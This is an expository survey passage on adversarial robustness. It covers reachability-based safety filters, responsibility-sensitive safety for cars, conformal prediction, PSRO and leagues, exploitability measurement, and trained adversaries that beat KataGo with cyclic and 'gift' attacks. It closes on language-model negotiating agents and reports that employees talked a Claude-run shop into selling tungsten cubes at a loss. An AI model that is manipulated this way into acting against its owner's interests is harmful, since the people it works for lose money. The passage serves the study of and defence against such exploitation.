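*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* treats an encounter as a zero-sum game against an adversary who wants a collision. It requires the other side's physical limits but no model of its intentions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. In some states, one aircraft can force a violation whatever the other does, even though they are still much more than five miles apart. The method computes all such states so that the agent can avoid them.

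Let $s$ be the state, meaning the positions, headings and speeds of both sides, and let $g(s)$ be the safety margin, here the distance between the aircraft minus five miles. The value $V_n(s)$ is the smallest margin that the agent can be sure of keeping over the next $n$ steps. It starts from $V_0=g$ and follows

$$V_n(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_b V_{n-1}\big(f(s,a,b)\big)\Big\},$$

where $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ is the opponent's and $f$ gives the next state. In words, the guaranteed margin is the smaller of the margin now and the best that the agent can secure from the next step on. The opponent chooses $b$ after seeing $a$, so the agent gets no benefit from hiding its choice. If the value is negative, the opponent can force a violation.

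Suppose the agent flies along a straight route and a faster aircraft behind it can gain up to 1 mile a minute, even when the agent flies at full speed. If they are $z$ miles apart, the value is $z-5$ with no time left, $z-6$ with one minute left and $z-15$ with ten minutes left. The agent is safe for ten minutes only if it starts at least 15 miles ahead, and no starting distance is safe if there is no time limit. Real aircraft can also turn, which makes the calculation much harder.

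In continuous time, with $\tau$ for the time left and $f$ now giving the rate at which the state changes, the equation becomes

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}-\max_a\min_b \nabla V\cdot f(s,a,b),\;V-g(s)\Big\}=0.$$

The value never exceeds the current margin. Where it is lower, it changes with $\tau$ at the rate that results when both sides act optimally.

### Overriding the planner only at the edge

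A *safety filter* uses this value to supervise an ordinary planner. While the value is positive, the planner can choose any action. When the value reaches zero, the filter takes over and chooses the action that keeps the value highest against the worst reply. In the example, the planner may slow the agent down when the other aircraft is 20 miles behind, but once the value reaches zero, the filter makes the agent fly at full speed.

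Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that this kind of filter can switch on and off rapidly when the planner keeps heading for the edge. A *control barrier function* gives smoother control by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. For example, the rule might allow the margin to shrink by at most half its current size per second. A robot 10 m from the edge could then approach it at 5 m/s at most, and a robot 2 m away at only 1 m/s. The filter picks the allowed action closest to the planner's.

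A safety rule is useless if the vehicle cannot brake hard enough to follow it. In a racing example by Wang and colleagues, a barrier function designed without regard to the car's acceleration limits classified many unsafe states as safe. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares safety filters for simulated self-driving vehicles. Only the filters that always kept a workable backup manoeuvre available avoided all collisions. A filter that checked only one step ahead still had collisions, even though it used the vehicles' exact shapes.

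Filters also intervene when they don't need to. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested a filter on simulated vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Without the filter, vehicles collided in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter prevented all of these collisions, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

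### What a learned value function can certify

The usual way to solve the value equation is on a grid of states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 points per dimension for two aircraft. Their relative position and heading take three numbers, so the grid has about 530,000 points. Describing each aircraft separately takes six numbers, which would require 280 billion points. Three vehicles would take nine numbers and $1.5\times10^{17}$ points. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six dimensions.

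DeepReach, a 2021 method, replaces the grid with a neural network trained until the value equation nearly holds at randomly chosen states. It penalises errors in both directions equally, although overestimating the value is much more dangerous because the network may then classify an unsafe state as safe.

ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, instead trains the network to make the value fall slightly faster than the equation requires, by a margin $\varepsilon$. An exact solution of this modified equation would never label an unsafe state safe, and it would be at most $\varepsilon\tau$ below the true value. A trained network only approximates that solution. In the six-number version of the aircraft problem, DeepReach misclassified 1.2% of unsafe states as safe, while ConDR misclassified 0.06%. ConDR also misclassified more safe states as unsafe, 0.65% compared with 0.32% for DeepReach.

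Givens and colleagues then simulated pursuits that started from states known to be safe. The table shows how often the aircraft collided.

| Description of the aircraft and type of pursuer | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers, flies straight at the agent | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Three numbers, learned adversary | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Six numbers, flies straight at the agent | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
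| Six numbers, learned adversary | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

Both filters overrode the planner in about 4% to 7% of steps, so ConDR was safer with almost no extra interventions. But an exact filter would have had no collisions from these starting states. The 7.8% in the last row is also far higher than the 0.06% of unsafe states that ConDR misjudged. One likely reason is that a filter must choose the right evasive action as well as detect danger, and that action depends on the slope of the learned function, which can be wrong even where the function's sign is right.

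Nobody can compute the true values for a drone described by 13 numbers, so Givens and colleagues couldn't compare the learned function with them. Instead, they tested the function at 200,000 random points. This gives a limit on the error that, with 99.9% confidence, holds for 99% of randomly chosen points. A full guarantee would need a limit that holds everywhere, because an adversary may steer the agent into the other 1%.

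A designer can also simulate complete encounters. If $N$ independent runs all end safely, the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, where $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$. For example, 688 safe runs are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The result applies only to the starting states and opponents that the simulation drew from.

Some methods do prove safety at every state. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for states where a neural network breaks the safety conditions, retrains the network on them, and then uses an exact solver to try to prove that no such states remain. But the proof applies to a neural model of the system's motion learned from sampled data, so the real system may still crash if that model is wrong.

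Givens and colleagues measured how much error of this kind ConDR can tolerate. They made the pursuer faster and the agent slower than the filter assumed, by the same percentage, and varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 10%. The collision rate stayed level until the speed error roughly matched $\varepsilon$, then rose. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the filter tolerates more error but maps unsafe states less accurately.

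### Rules of the road as assumptions

A self-driving car that allowed for every physically possible move by other vehicles could never use a motorway, where it may be surrounded by vehicles that could swerve into it. It has to leave some moves out of the worst case, as in maximin over a restricted set. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases the restriction on the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Its *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS) model turns this duty into formulas for safe distances and rules for what to do when the distance becomes unsafe.

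They wanted a proof because test driving can't provide enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take around a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Simulation can also fall short. A simulator that predicts accidents well for one way of driving may fail for another, because the new way may confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't model.

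The simplest RSS formula is for one car following another. The worst case is that the lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the follower speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ the follower's reaction time, $A$ its greatest acceleration during that time, $B_r$ the braking it can be relied on to apply, and $B_f$ the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The safe gap is

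$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12A\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+A\rho)^2}{2B_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B_f},$$

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are how far the follower travels before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 1 s to react, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². If it does accelerate, it travels 21 m and reaches 22 m/s before braking, then needs another 60.5 m to stop. If the lead car can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The table shows how the gap depends on the assumed braking, and how many 5 m long cars could pass along one lane if all of them kept this gap.

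| Hardest braking assumed for the lead car | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 81.5 m | 830 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | 1,970 |

Assuming that the lead car brakes at no more than 4 m/s², rather than 8, raises the lane's capacity by more than two thirds. But if the follower leaves a 31.5 m gap and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). Because the follower can't see how good the lead car's brakes are, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers. Every driver would then also know what the others are entitled to assume.

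Improving the following car is a safer way to shorten the gap than assuming more about the car in front. Halving the reaction time to 0.5 s cuts the gap from 56.5 m to 40.4 m without changing the assumed worst case. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 3.3 m, which matters for driving software that runs partly on computers outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the method to such software.

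RSS can also work as a safety filter. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the planner drives as long as the gap to the car in front is safe. When it isn't, a simple braking controller takes over until the gap is safe again by some margin. The car provably never hits the one in front, because the RSS formula still leaves just enough room for the braking response when the gap first becomes unsafe.

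The proof doesn't cover everything that other drivers might do in response to the car. A gap of 56.5 m may tempt someone to merge into it, which would leave the car much too close to a new lead car. RSS has a rule against cutting in recklessly, so the other driver would be at fault, but the rule can't prevent the crash. RSS guarantees that the car won't cause an accident, but it rules out accidents altogether only if everyone follows the rules and stays within the assumed limits.

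### Predicted regions for other agents

Traffic rules don't specify where a pedestrian will walk, but a designer can use *conformal prediction* to draw a region around each predicted path that is large enough to contain the true path with a chosen probability. The method uses recorded paths of real pedestrians and doesn't require assumptions about how people decide where to go.

The designer first compares the predictor's output with recorded paths that it wasn't trained on. Each path gets a score, which is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. For $N$ recorded paths and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the radius of the region is the $k$-th smallest score, with

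$$k=\lceil(N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With 99 recorded paths and $\alpha=0.1$, the radius is the 90th smallest score. If the new pedestrian comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. If the radius is 0.6 m and the car must stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian, the car plans to stay at least 1.4 m from the predicted path.

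This can be much less cautious than allowing for every path a person could physically take, but the guarantee is again an average, here over pedestrians. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 recorded paths, and with exactly 999, the radius is the largest recorded error. The guarantee fails if the new pedestrians differ from the recorded ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes, and adapts the method to allow for them.

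The car itself can cause the same problem. Once it has a smaller region to avoid, it drives faster or closer to pedestrians, who then walk differently from those in the record. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift and gives conditions under which repeated recalibration stabilizes.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, offer a guarantee for each round of recalibration as well. The car starts with a radius large enough to be safe and drives the same way many times while it collects data. Let $q$ be the radius that fits these data. Before the car changes its plan, it adds an allowance for how people may react:

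$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta\times(\text{size of the change in plan}),$$

where $\beta$ is the most that the other agents' paths can shift for each unit of change in the car's controls. The new plan also depends on the new radius, so the car has to find a pair that fit together. If each metre of change in the radius can shift the others' paths by at most $\kappa$ metres, and the data call for a smaller radius than the current $r$, a safe choice is

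$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

The method was tested in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the car's predictor ignores this reaction. The target was for the predicted region to contain the pedestrian 90% of the time. Methods that measured the error only once used a radius of about 0.54 m, and the pedestrian left the region in almost every run. A method that recalibrated without the extra allowance did equally badly in the early rounds but recovered later. The new method stayed at or above 90% throughout, with a final radius of about 0.78 m. The calculated guarantee no longer applied when the pedestrian left the region, although this didn't necessarily mean a collision, especially as the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

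In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. It began with a radius of 8 m, although the radius calculated from the first data was only 1.31 m. With $\kappa=0.6$, the formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.8 m. After five rounds the radius was about 1 m, and the quadcopter's score for progress towards its goal had risen from 1.6 to 2.68. There were no collisions with any of the methods, probably because the other five quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

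The designer still has to know how strongly others can react, which for human pedestrians may be as hard to find out as where they will walk. The proof that the radius settles also requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter test. Each round used 200 runs with the quadcopters and 1,000 with the pedestrian, which is practical for a fleet of cars on the same route but not for a single car meeting a pedestrian for the first time.

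### Narrowing the possibilities during the encounter

A car can also learn about the particular person in front of it. *Deception Game* (2023) includes this learning in the reachability calculation. The state contains both the physical situation and the agent's current beliefs, and the calculation accounts for how the opponent's next moves will change those beliefs. This lets the agent be less cautious now if it can count on learning in time whether it needs to evade.

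*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses the example of a car approaching someone who is crossing the road. The person may be walking or riding a Segway, and may be heading for any of nine places. A walker can move along the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. The car updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, then prepares only for moves that fit a type whose probability is still high enough, for instance at least 20%.

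This makes an 18-number state, so both this filter and the ordinary one it was compared with had to be learned. In 1,000 trials against an adversary trained to cause failures, they performed as follows:

| Filter | Trials without a safety failure | Trials in which the car completed its task |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state only | 77.7% | 37.6% |
| Physical state and beliefs | 94.3% | 99.8% |

The completion rate in the first row is low because the filter prepares for every possible move. The low safety rate is more surprising, because an exact filter that allowed for every move would keep the system safe from any starting state it correctly classified as safe. The failures probably came from errors in the learned function, or from trials that began in states where safety was impossible.

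The adversary also learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that kept the car's probabilities nearly equal, so the car took longer to tell what kind of person it was facing. The filter's safety proof assumes that the person makes only moves the car is still preparing for. In a larger test of 20,000 runs, this assumption did not hold in 475, and 338 of those (71%) ended in a safety failure. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 (0.5%) did.

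Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the car was likely to misjudge the person, and excluded them. This raised the safety rate that the tests could certify from 97.34% to 99.21%, while excluding fewer than 5% of starting situations. In the excluded situations, the car would hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter.

Even so, these percentages hold only for the one adversary in the tests and assume that the filter doesn't change how people behave. Hu expects from experience that less aggressive opponents will cause no more failures than this adversary did, but the certificate doesn't cover that claim. People who learn that such cars always give way might start crossing in front of them more often, and from closer distances than in any of the tests.

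## Training on many opponents and searching for the one that wins

Games such as Go and Stratego are too large to solve, so programs learn them by playing millions of games and adjusting a neural network towards the moves that led to wins. Such a program learns to deal with the opponents it meets in training, so its designer has to choose those opponents and then find out how much a different opponent could win against it.

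### Why self-play can go in circles

In *self-play*, the program trains against copies of itself. These opponents are easy to produce and always have the right level of skill. But a learning program usually keeps only its latest network, which has no safety guarantee, whereas counterfactual regret minimisation outputs the average of its strategies from all rounds.

A program that trains only against its latest version can end up repeating the same strategies, as happens in the number game Plus One. In this game, a number that is one higher than the opponent's wins $1, and a number that is higher by more loses $2. Suppose a program starts by always writing 1 and then repeatedly learns the best response to its latest version. It moves to 2, then to 3, then back to 1, which wins $2 from 3. Each version loses at least $1 a round to a best response, but the training record looks like steady progress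 because every version beats the one before it.

Self-play can also leave blind spots. If the program never steers towards some kind of position, neither does its copy, so it never learns to play that position well. The Go results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) suggest that this can still matter at high levels of skill. Some researchers had expected it to matter less there, and the paper cites an argument that circles like the one in Plus One become rarer in real games as players improve.

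### Keeping the old opponents

The *double oracle* method avoids the circle by remembering earlier strategies:

1. Give each player a short list of strategies.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only the strategies on their lists.
3. Find each player's best response to that equilibrium among all the strategies in the full game.
4. If a best response earns more than the equilibrium does, add it to that player's list and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

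In Plus One, suppose both lists start with the number 1. The best response to 1 is 2, so the method adds 2 to both lists. The equilibrium is then to write 2 every time, and the best response to that is 3. Once 3 is on the lists too, the equilibrium is the same mixture as in the full game. Every higher number loses to this mixture on average, so the method stops with the game solved and three numbers on each list, even if the rules allow a thousand.

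*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which extends this to large games. The lists now contain trained networks. Each player starts with one network that plays at random. PSRO simulates matches between the networks to fill in a table of average payoffs, and a solver uses the table to choose how often each network should play. PSRO then trains a new network against opponents drawn with those probabilities. Since these opponents don't learn, training the new network is an ordinary single-player learning problem. If the solver always chose the newest network, it would bring back the circle of 1, 2 and 3.

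PSRO loses the double oracle's guarantee because training may not find the best response. If the new network fails to beat the current mixture, either the mixture is close to equilibrium or the training was poor. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that the training also needs a lot of data. The payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. With 20 networks per player, it has 400 entries for two players and 64 million for six. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to choose a small set of networks that still represents the full game well.

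A new network can also overfit to the current mixture. In Plus One, 3 is the best response when the equilibrium mixture no longer includes 1, but 3 loses $2 to 1. The 2017 paper therefore gives every network on the list some minimum chance of playing.

AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a *league* of agents that included *exploiters*. Its main agents played against themselves and past members of the league, most often those that tended to beat them. Some exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter didn't need to be a good all-round player, because if it won with just one trick, the main agents had to learn to stop that trick. The designers reset exploiters from time to time so that they would look for new weaknesses.

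### Networks that adapt to the opponent in front of them

PSRO and leagues are meant to produce a strategy that does well against everyone. A network can instead take the record of the match so far as input and adjust its play to the current opponent without changing its weights. It learned in training which responses suit which kinds of record, so it can model the opponent and respond in one calculation.

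GSCU ("greedy when sure and conservative when uncertain") is a 2022 method. Before play, it learns to summarise each training opponent as a short list of numbers and trains a network to respond to any such summary. During play, it estimates the current opponent's summary and uses a learning rule like EXP3 to choose between the network's response to that summary and a fixed cautious strategy, depending on which has been earning more reward.

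In *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (2024), Jing and colleagues trained a *transformer*, a neural network that processes sequences. Given the record of play, it chooses a response, predicts the opponent's actions and estimates the value of a position. The agent uses the predictions to search a few moves ahead before it acts.

*StratFormer* applies a transformer to Leduc poker. Its training population was 50 opponents made by distorting an equilibrium strategy, with exploitabilities from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand. The agent first played an equilibrium strategy, with 15% random actions, while it learned to predict opponents. It then learned to respond to them. Against an opponent with exploitability $\varepsilon$, training gave the equilibrium strategy a weight of

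$$0.35\times\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.4}\Big)$$

and the best response the rest. The agent therefore learned to exploit very weak opponents fully and to be more careful against stronger ones.

The test used 12 new opponents, covering six styles at two strengths each. On average, StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium strategy on the same deals. Almost two thirds of the total gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821. The average gain against the other 11 was only 0.041. Against a player who called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play, probably because it kept bluffing someone who rarely folded.

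The comparison favoured StratFormer in one respect. The distortions only changed the proportions of actions that the equilibrium strategy already mixed. Equilibrium play gains nothing from such mistakes, so any successful exploitation would show up as a gain over equilibrium play.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent against three groups of opponents: a league of its strongest past versions, a wider set of past versions that might have odd weaknesses, and a few hand-written bad players, such as one that nearly always raises. One part of the agent's network summarises each past hand, and another processes the sequence of summaries. The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column averages the best-response values that the paper lists for each opponent.

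| Game and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem, past hands hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Hiding the past hands cut winnings by half or more, so the agent was using them. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that in Leduc it exploits new opponents just as well as familiar ones, because it won slightly more from the new ones. But the new opponents were also weaker, and the agent took about 72% of the available winnings from familiar opponents and 60% from new ones. In Kuhn poker the drop was larger, from about 94% to 49%.

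Neither StratFormer nor AlphaExploitem measures how much its agent could lose to a best response. Both test safety by playing the agent against an equilibrium strategy. StratFormer's agent did 0.05 worse than an equilibrium player would have done, and AlphaExploitem's came close to breaking even in Leduc. These results are weak evidence of safety. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper also breaks even on average against equilibrium play, but loses every round to an opponent who always throws scissors.

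Given any record of past hands, the agent's strategy for the next hand is a table of probabilities, and Leduc is small enough for a computer to find the exact best response to that strategy. CS-RNR runs this test before it uses a strategy. A full test of an adaptive agent would also have to include opponents who deliberately play badly for a while to create a misleading record.

### Measuring the worst case

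A program finds the best response to a known poker strategy by working through the whole game tree. On the way down, it tracks how likely the opponent is to have reached each point with each possible hand. At the end of each line of play, it calculates what each of its own possible hands would win on average. On the way back up, it picks the most profitable action for each hand.

Calculating a best response requires visiting every position once, and two-player limit hold'em has $9.17\times10^{17}$ positions. At three billion positions a second, this would take about ten years. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) cut the time to about a day.

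Most of the speedup came from following only the bets and shared cards, which an onlooker could see, and handling all of a player's possible hands (up to 1,326) together. This made the calculation roughly 110 times faster. Sorting hands by strength made it 7.7 times faster to work out who wins at the end. Treating equivalent suits as the same shrank the game tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces, which 72 processors could share.

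They could then measure programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. Results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (one of two versions) | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished first in the main event, although it was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO, which was even more exploitable, won the event for the highest total winnings. Match results between these programs were a poor guide to their worst-case performance. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found something similar in a digital card game, where closely matched agents were 28 points apart against a program that had learned to beat them, though with only one training run for each.

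Johanson and colleagues also found that more training can make a strategy less safe. As CFR ran longer on a simplified version of poker, the strategy's exploitability in that version kept falling. In the full game, its exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, because the strategy was fitting details of the simplification.

In a game as large as Go, the usual substitute for an exact best response is to freeze the agent and train an adversary to beat it. If $x$ is the frozen agent's strategy and $y'$ is the adversary's, then

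$$V-u(x,y')\;\le\;V-\min_y u(x,y).$$

The left side is what the adversary wins beyond its own game value, and the right side is the agent's exploitability. They are equal only if the adversary has found a best response, so the test gives a lower bound on exploitability. In Go, if the players alternate colours, the game value is a 50% chance of winning. An adversary that wins 97% of games therefore shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50. An adversary that wins only 10% gives no useful bound, since a better one might win every game.

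*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for an agent's weaknesses without training an adversary. It instead searches for situations that the agent handles badly. This is faster, but finding such a situation doesn't show that an opponent could bring it about.

In general-sum games, an adversary trained only to lower the agent's payoff may learn to ruin the game for both sides. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which the adversary stopped collecting coins, so every agent scored zero, however good it was. The remedy is to require the adversary to behave in a way that would be sensible with at least one possible partner. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, an adversary trained this way exposed a real fault in the agent, which relied on the two cooks always walking around each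 other clockwise.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its moves, but couldn't see the network's weights. Each adversary started from random play and practised against early versions of KataGo that did little or no search, moving on to stronger ones as it improved.

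The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training used. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked this strategy by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing was safe, then trained an adversary again.

The new adversary found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is much stronger than any human, and still won 72% against an unpatched version that examined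 ten million.

The adversary played Go poorly and lost to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs, and skilled humans could learn to use it without a computer.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun using, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer, in case the vulnerability came from KataGo's type of network, which is designed to detect local patterns.

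Each defence was then tested with an adversary trained specifically against it:

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round contest | Last adversary in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
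| Nine-round contest | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

They estimate that searching about 64 positions a move is enough to make KataGo superhuman. In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table used rings. To a person, these look like small variations on one trick, but a program that had learned to stop one version often lost to the next.

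The defences did help. In the nine-round contest, the program learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually more than 95% of the time. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions. More search also reduced the attack's win rate against the December 2023 network, from 65% to 27% at 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. But the separately trained adversary still used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat.

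Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause of the weakness, since the transformer had it too. A program that faces only opponents that play as it does may learn a way of judging groups that fails for rings, and never face an opponent that exploits the flaw. They suggest PSRO as one possible remedy. Another is to train against many more attacks, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

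The evidence from 2026 is less systematic. KataGo moved its main training run to transformers in August and September because they are stronger and more efficient. The 2024 results give little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness. Also in August, the former world number one Ke Jie said on a livestream that deliberately chaotic play could now beat the best Go programs, even when the program starts with nine extra stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark fits the earlier findings but isn't a test.

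A month earlier, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had won a match against KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). The match is weak evidence about the blind spot, because Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns. He won the second game by simplifying the position and protecting his lead rather than setting a trap (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). Someone has to train a new adversary against the new networks to find out whether rings can still beat them.

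### A test plan

The test should begin with opponents that the agent never met in training and that come from a different source. StratFormer's test opponents were new, but they were generated the same way as its training opponents. Programs written by other teams, or records of human play, would be a harder test. For each opponent, the designer should report what the agent won, what an equilibrium strategy would have won and, where possible, what a best response would have won. Without the best-response figure, it is hard to tell whether an agent won more because it played better or because its opponent was weaker. The designer should also report the worst result next to the average, because one very weak opponent can greatly raise the average.

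Detecting a small difference between agents takes many games. A win rate measured over 1,000 games has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 9,600 games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* fixed the number of games in advance, which prevents researchers from stopping when their agent happens to be ahead. In card games, replaying the same deals with each agent removes much of the luck.

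Next, the designer should test the frozen agent against an adversary that adapts to it. The designer should compute an exact best response if possible. Otherwise, the designer should train several adversaries from different starting points, because one may get stuck where another succeeds. In Go, the adversary that found the gift attack started from an early, half-trained version of the original adversary. The designer should report each adversary's win rate, how much computing it used, what it could see of the agent, and how much search the agent did. If the agent learns during a match, the adversary must play whole matches so that it has a chance to mislead the agent before exploiting it.

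The agent should also face opponents that change midway, at a point it can't anticipate. Only one of AlphaExploitem's test opponents did this, a Kuhn poker player who switched between reckless betting and constant folding every 50 hands. Murgoci and colleagues list the lack of such tests as a limitation. Some opponents should start weak and suddenly play well, to measure the agent's total loss after the switch and how many rounds it takes to return to safe play. Others should start strong and become weak, to measure how long the agent takes to notice.

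After any repair, the designer has to train new adversaries and test again. KataGo's defended networks did well against the original cyclic adversary, and that result alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

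## Language-model agents that bargain and compete with strangers

A *language model* is a neural network that produces text and can operate other software. People are starting to let agents built on language models shop, sell and haggle for them, often against other language models. These agents may have to deal with strangers who can write anything, whereas KataGo's opponents can only place stones on a board.

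Most of the methods so far need a list of possible moves and a payoff for each outcome. In a conversation about buying a bike, "I might manage $80" could be an offer, a hint or a bluff, and nobody can list everything the other side might write. The payoffs are also vague, because the agent's owner may only have asked for "a good bike". In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for the company's employees after a five-minute chat about what they liked to read. The agents' rankings of the books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly.

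A program can compute an equilibrium only when the moves and payoffs are fixed, as they are in simplified versions of the problem. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses one such version, a supply-chain negotiation in which rational agents should agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. More capable models captured more of the available gain and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

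Opponents can also exploit an agent through the messages they send it. A poker player has to play some hands badly to create a false impression, but an opponent in a chat can lie without giving anything up. When Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations over a price

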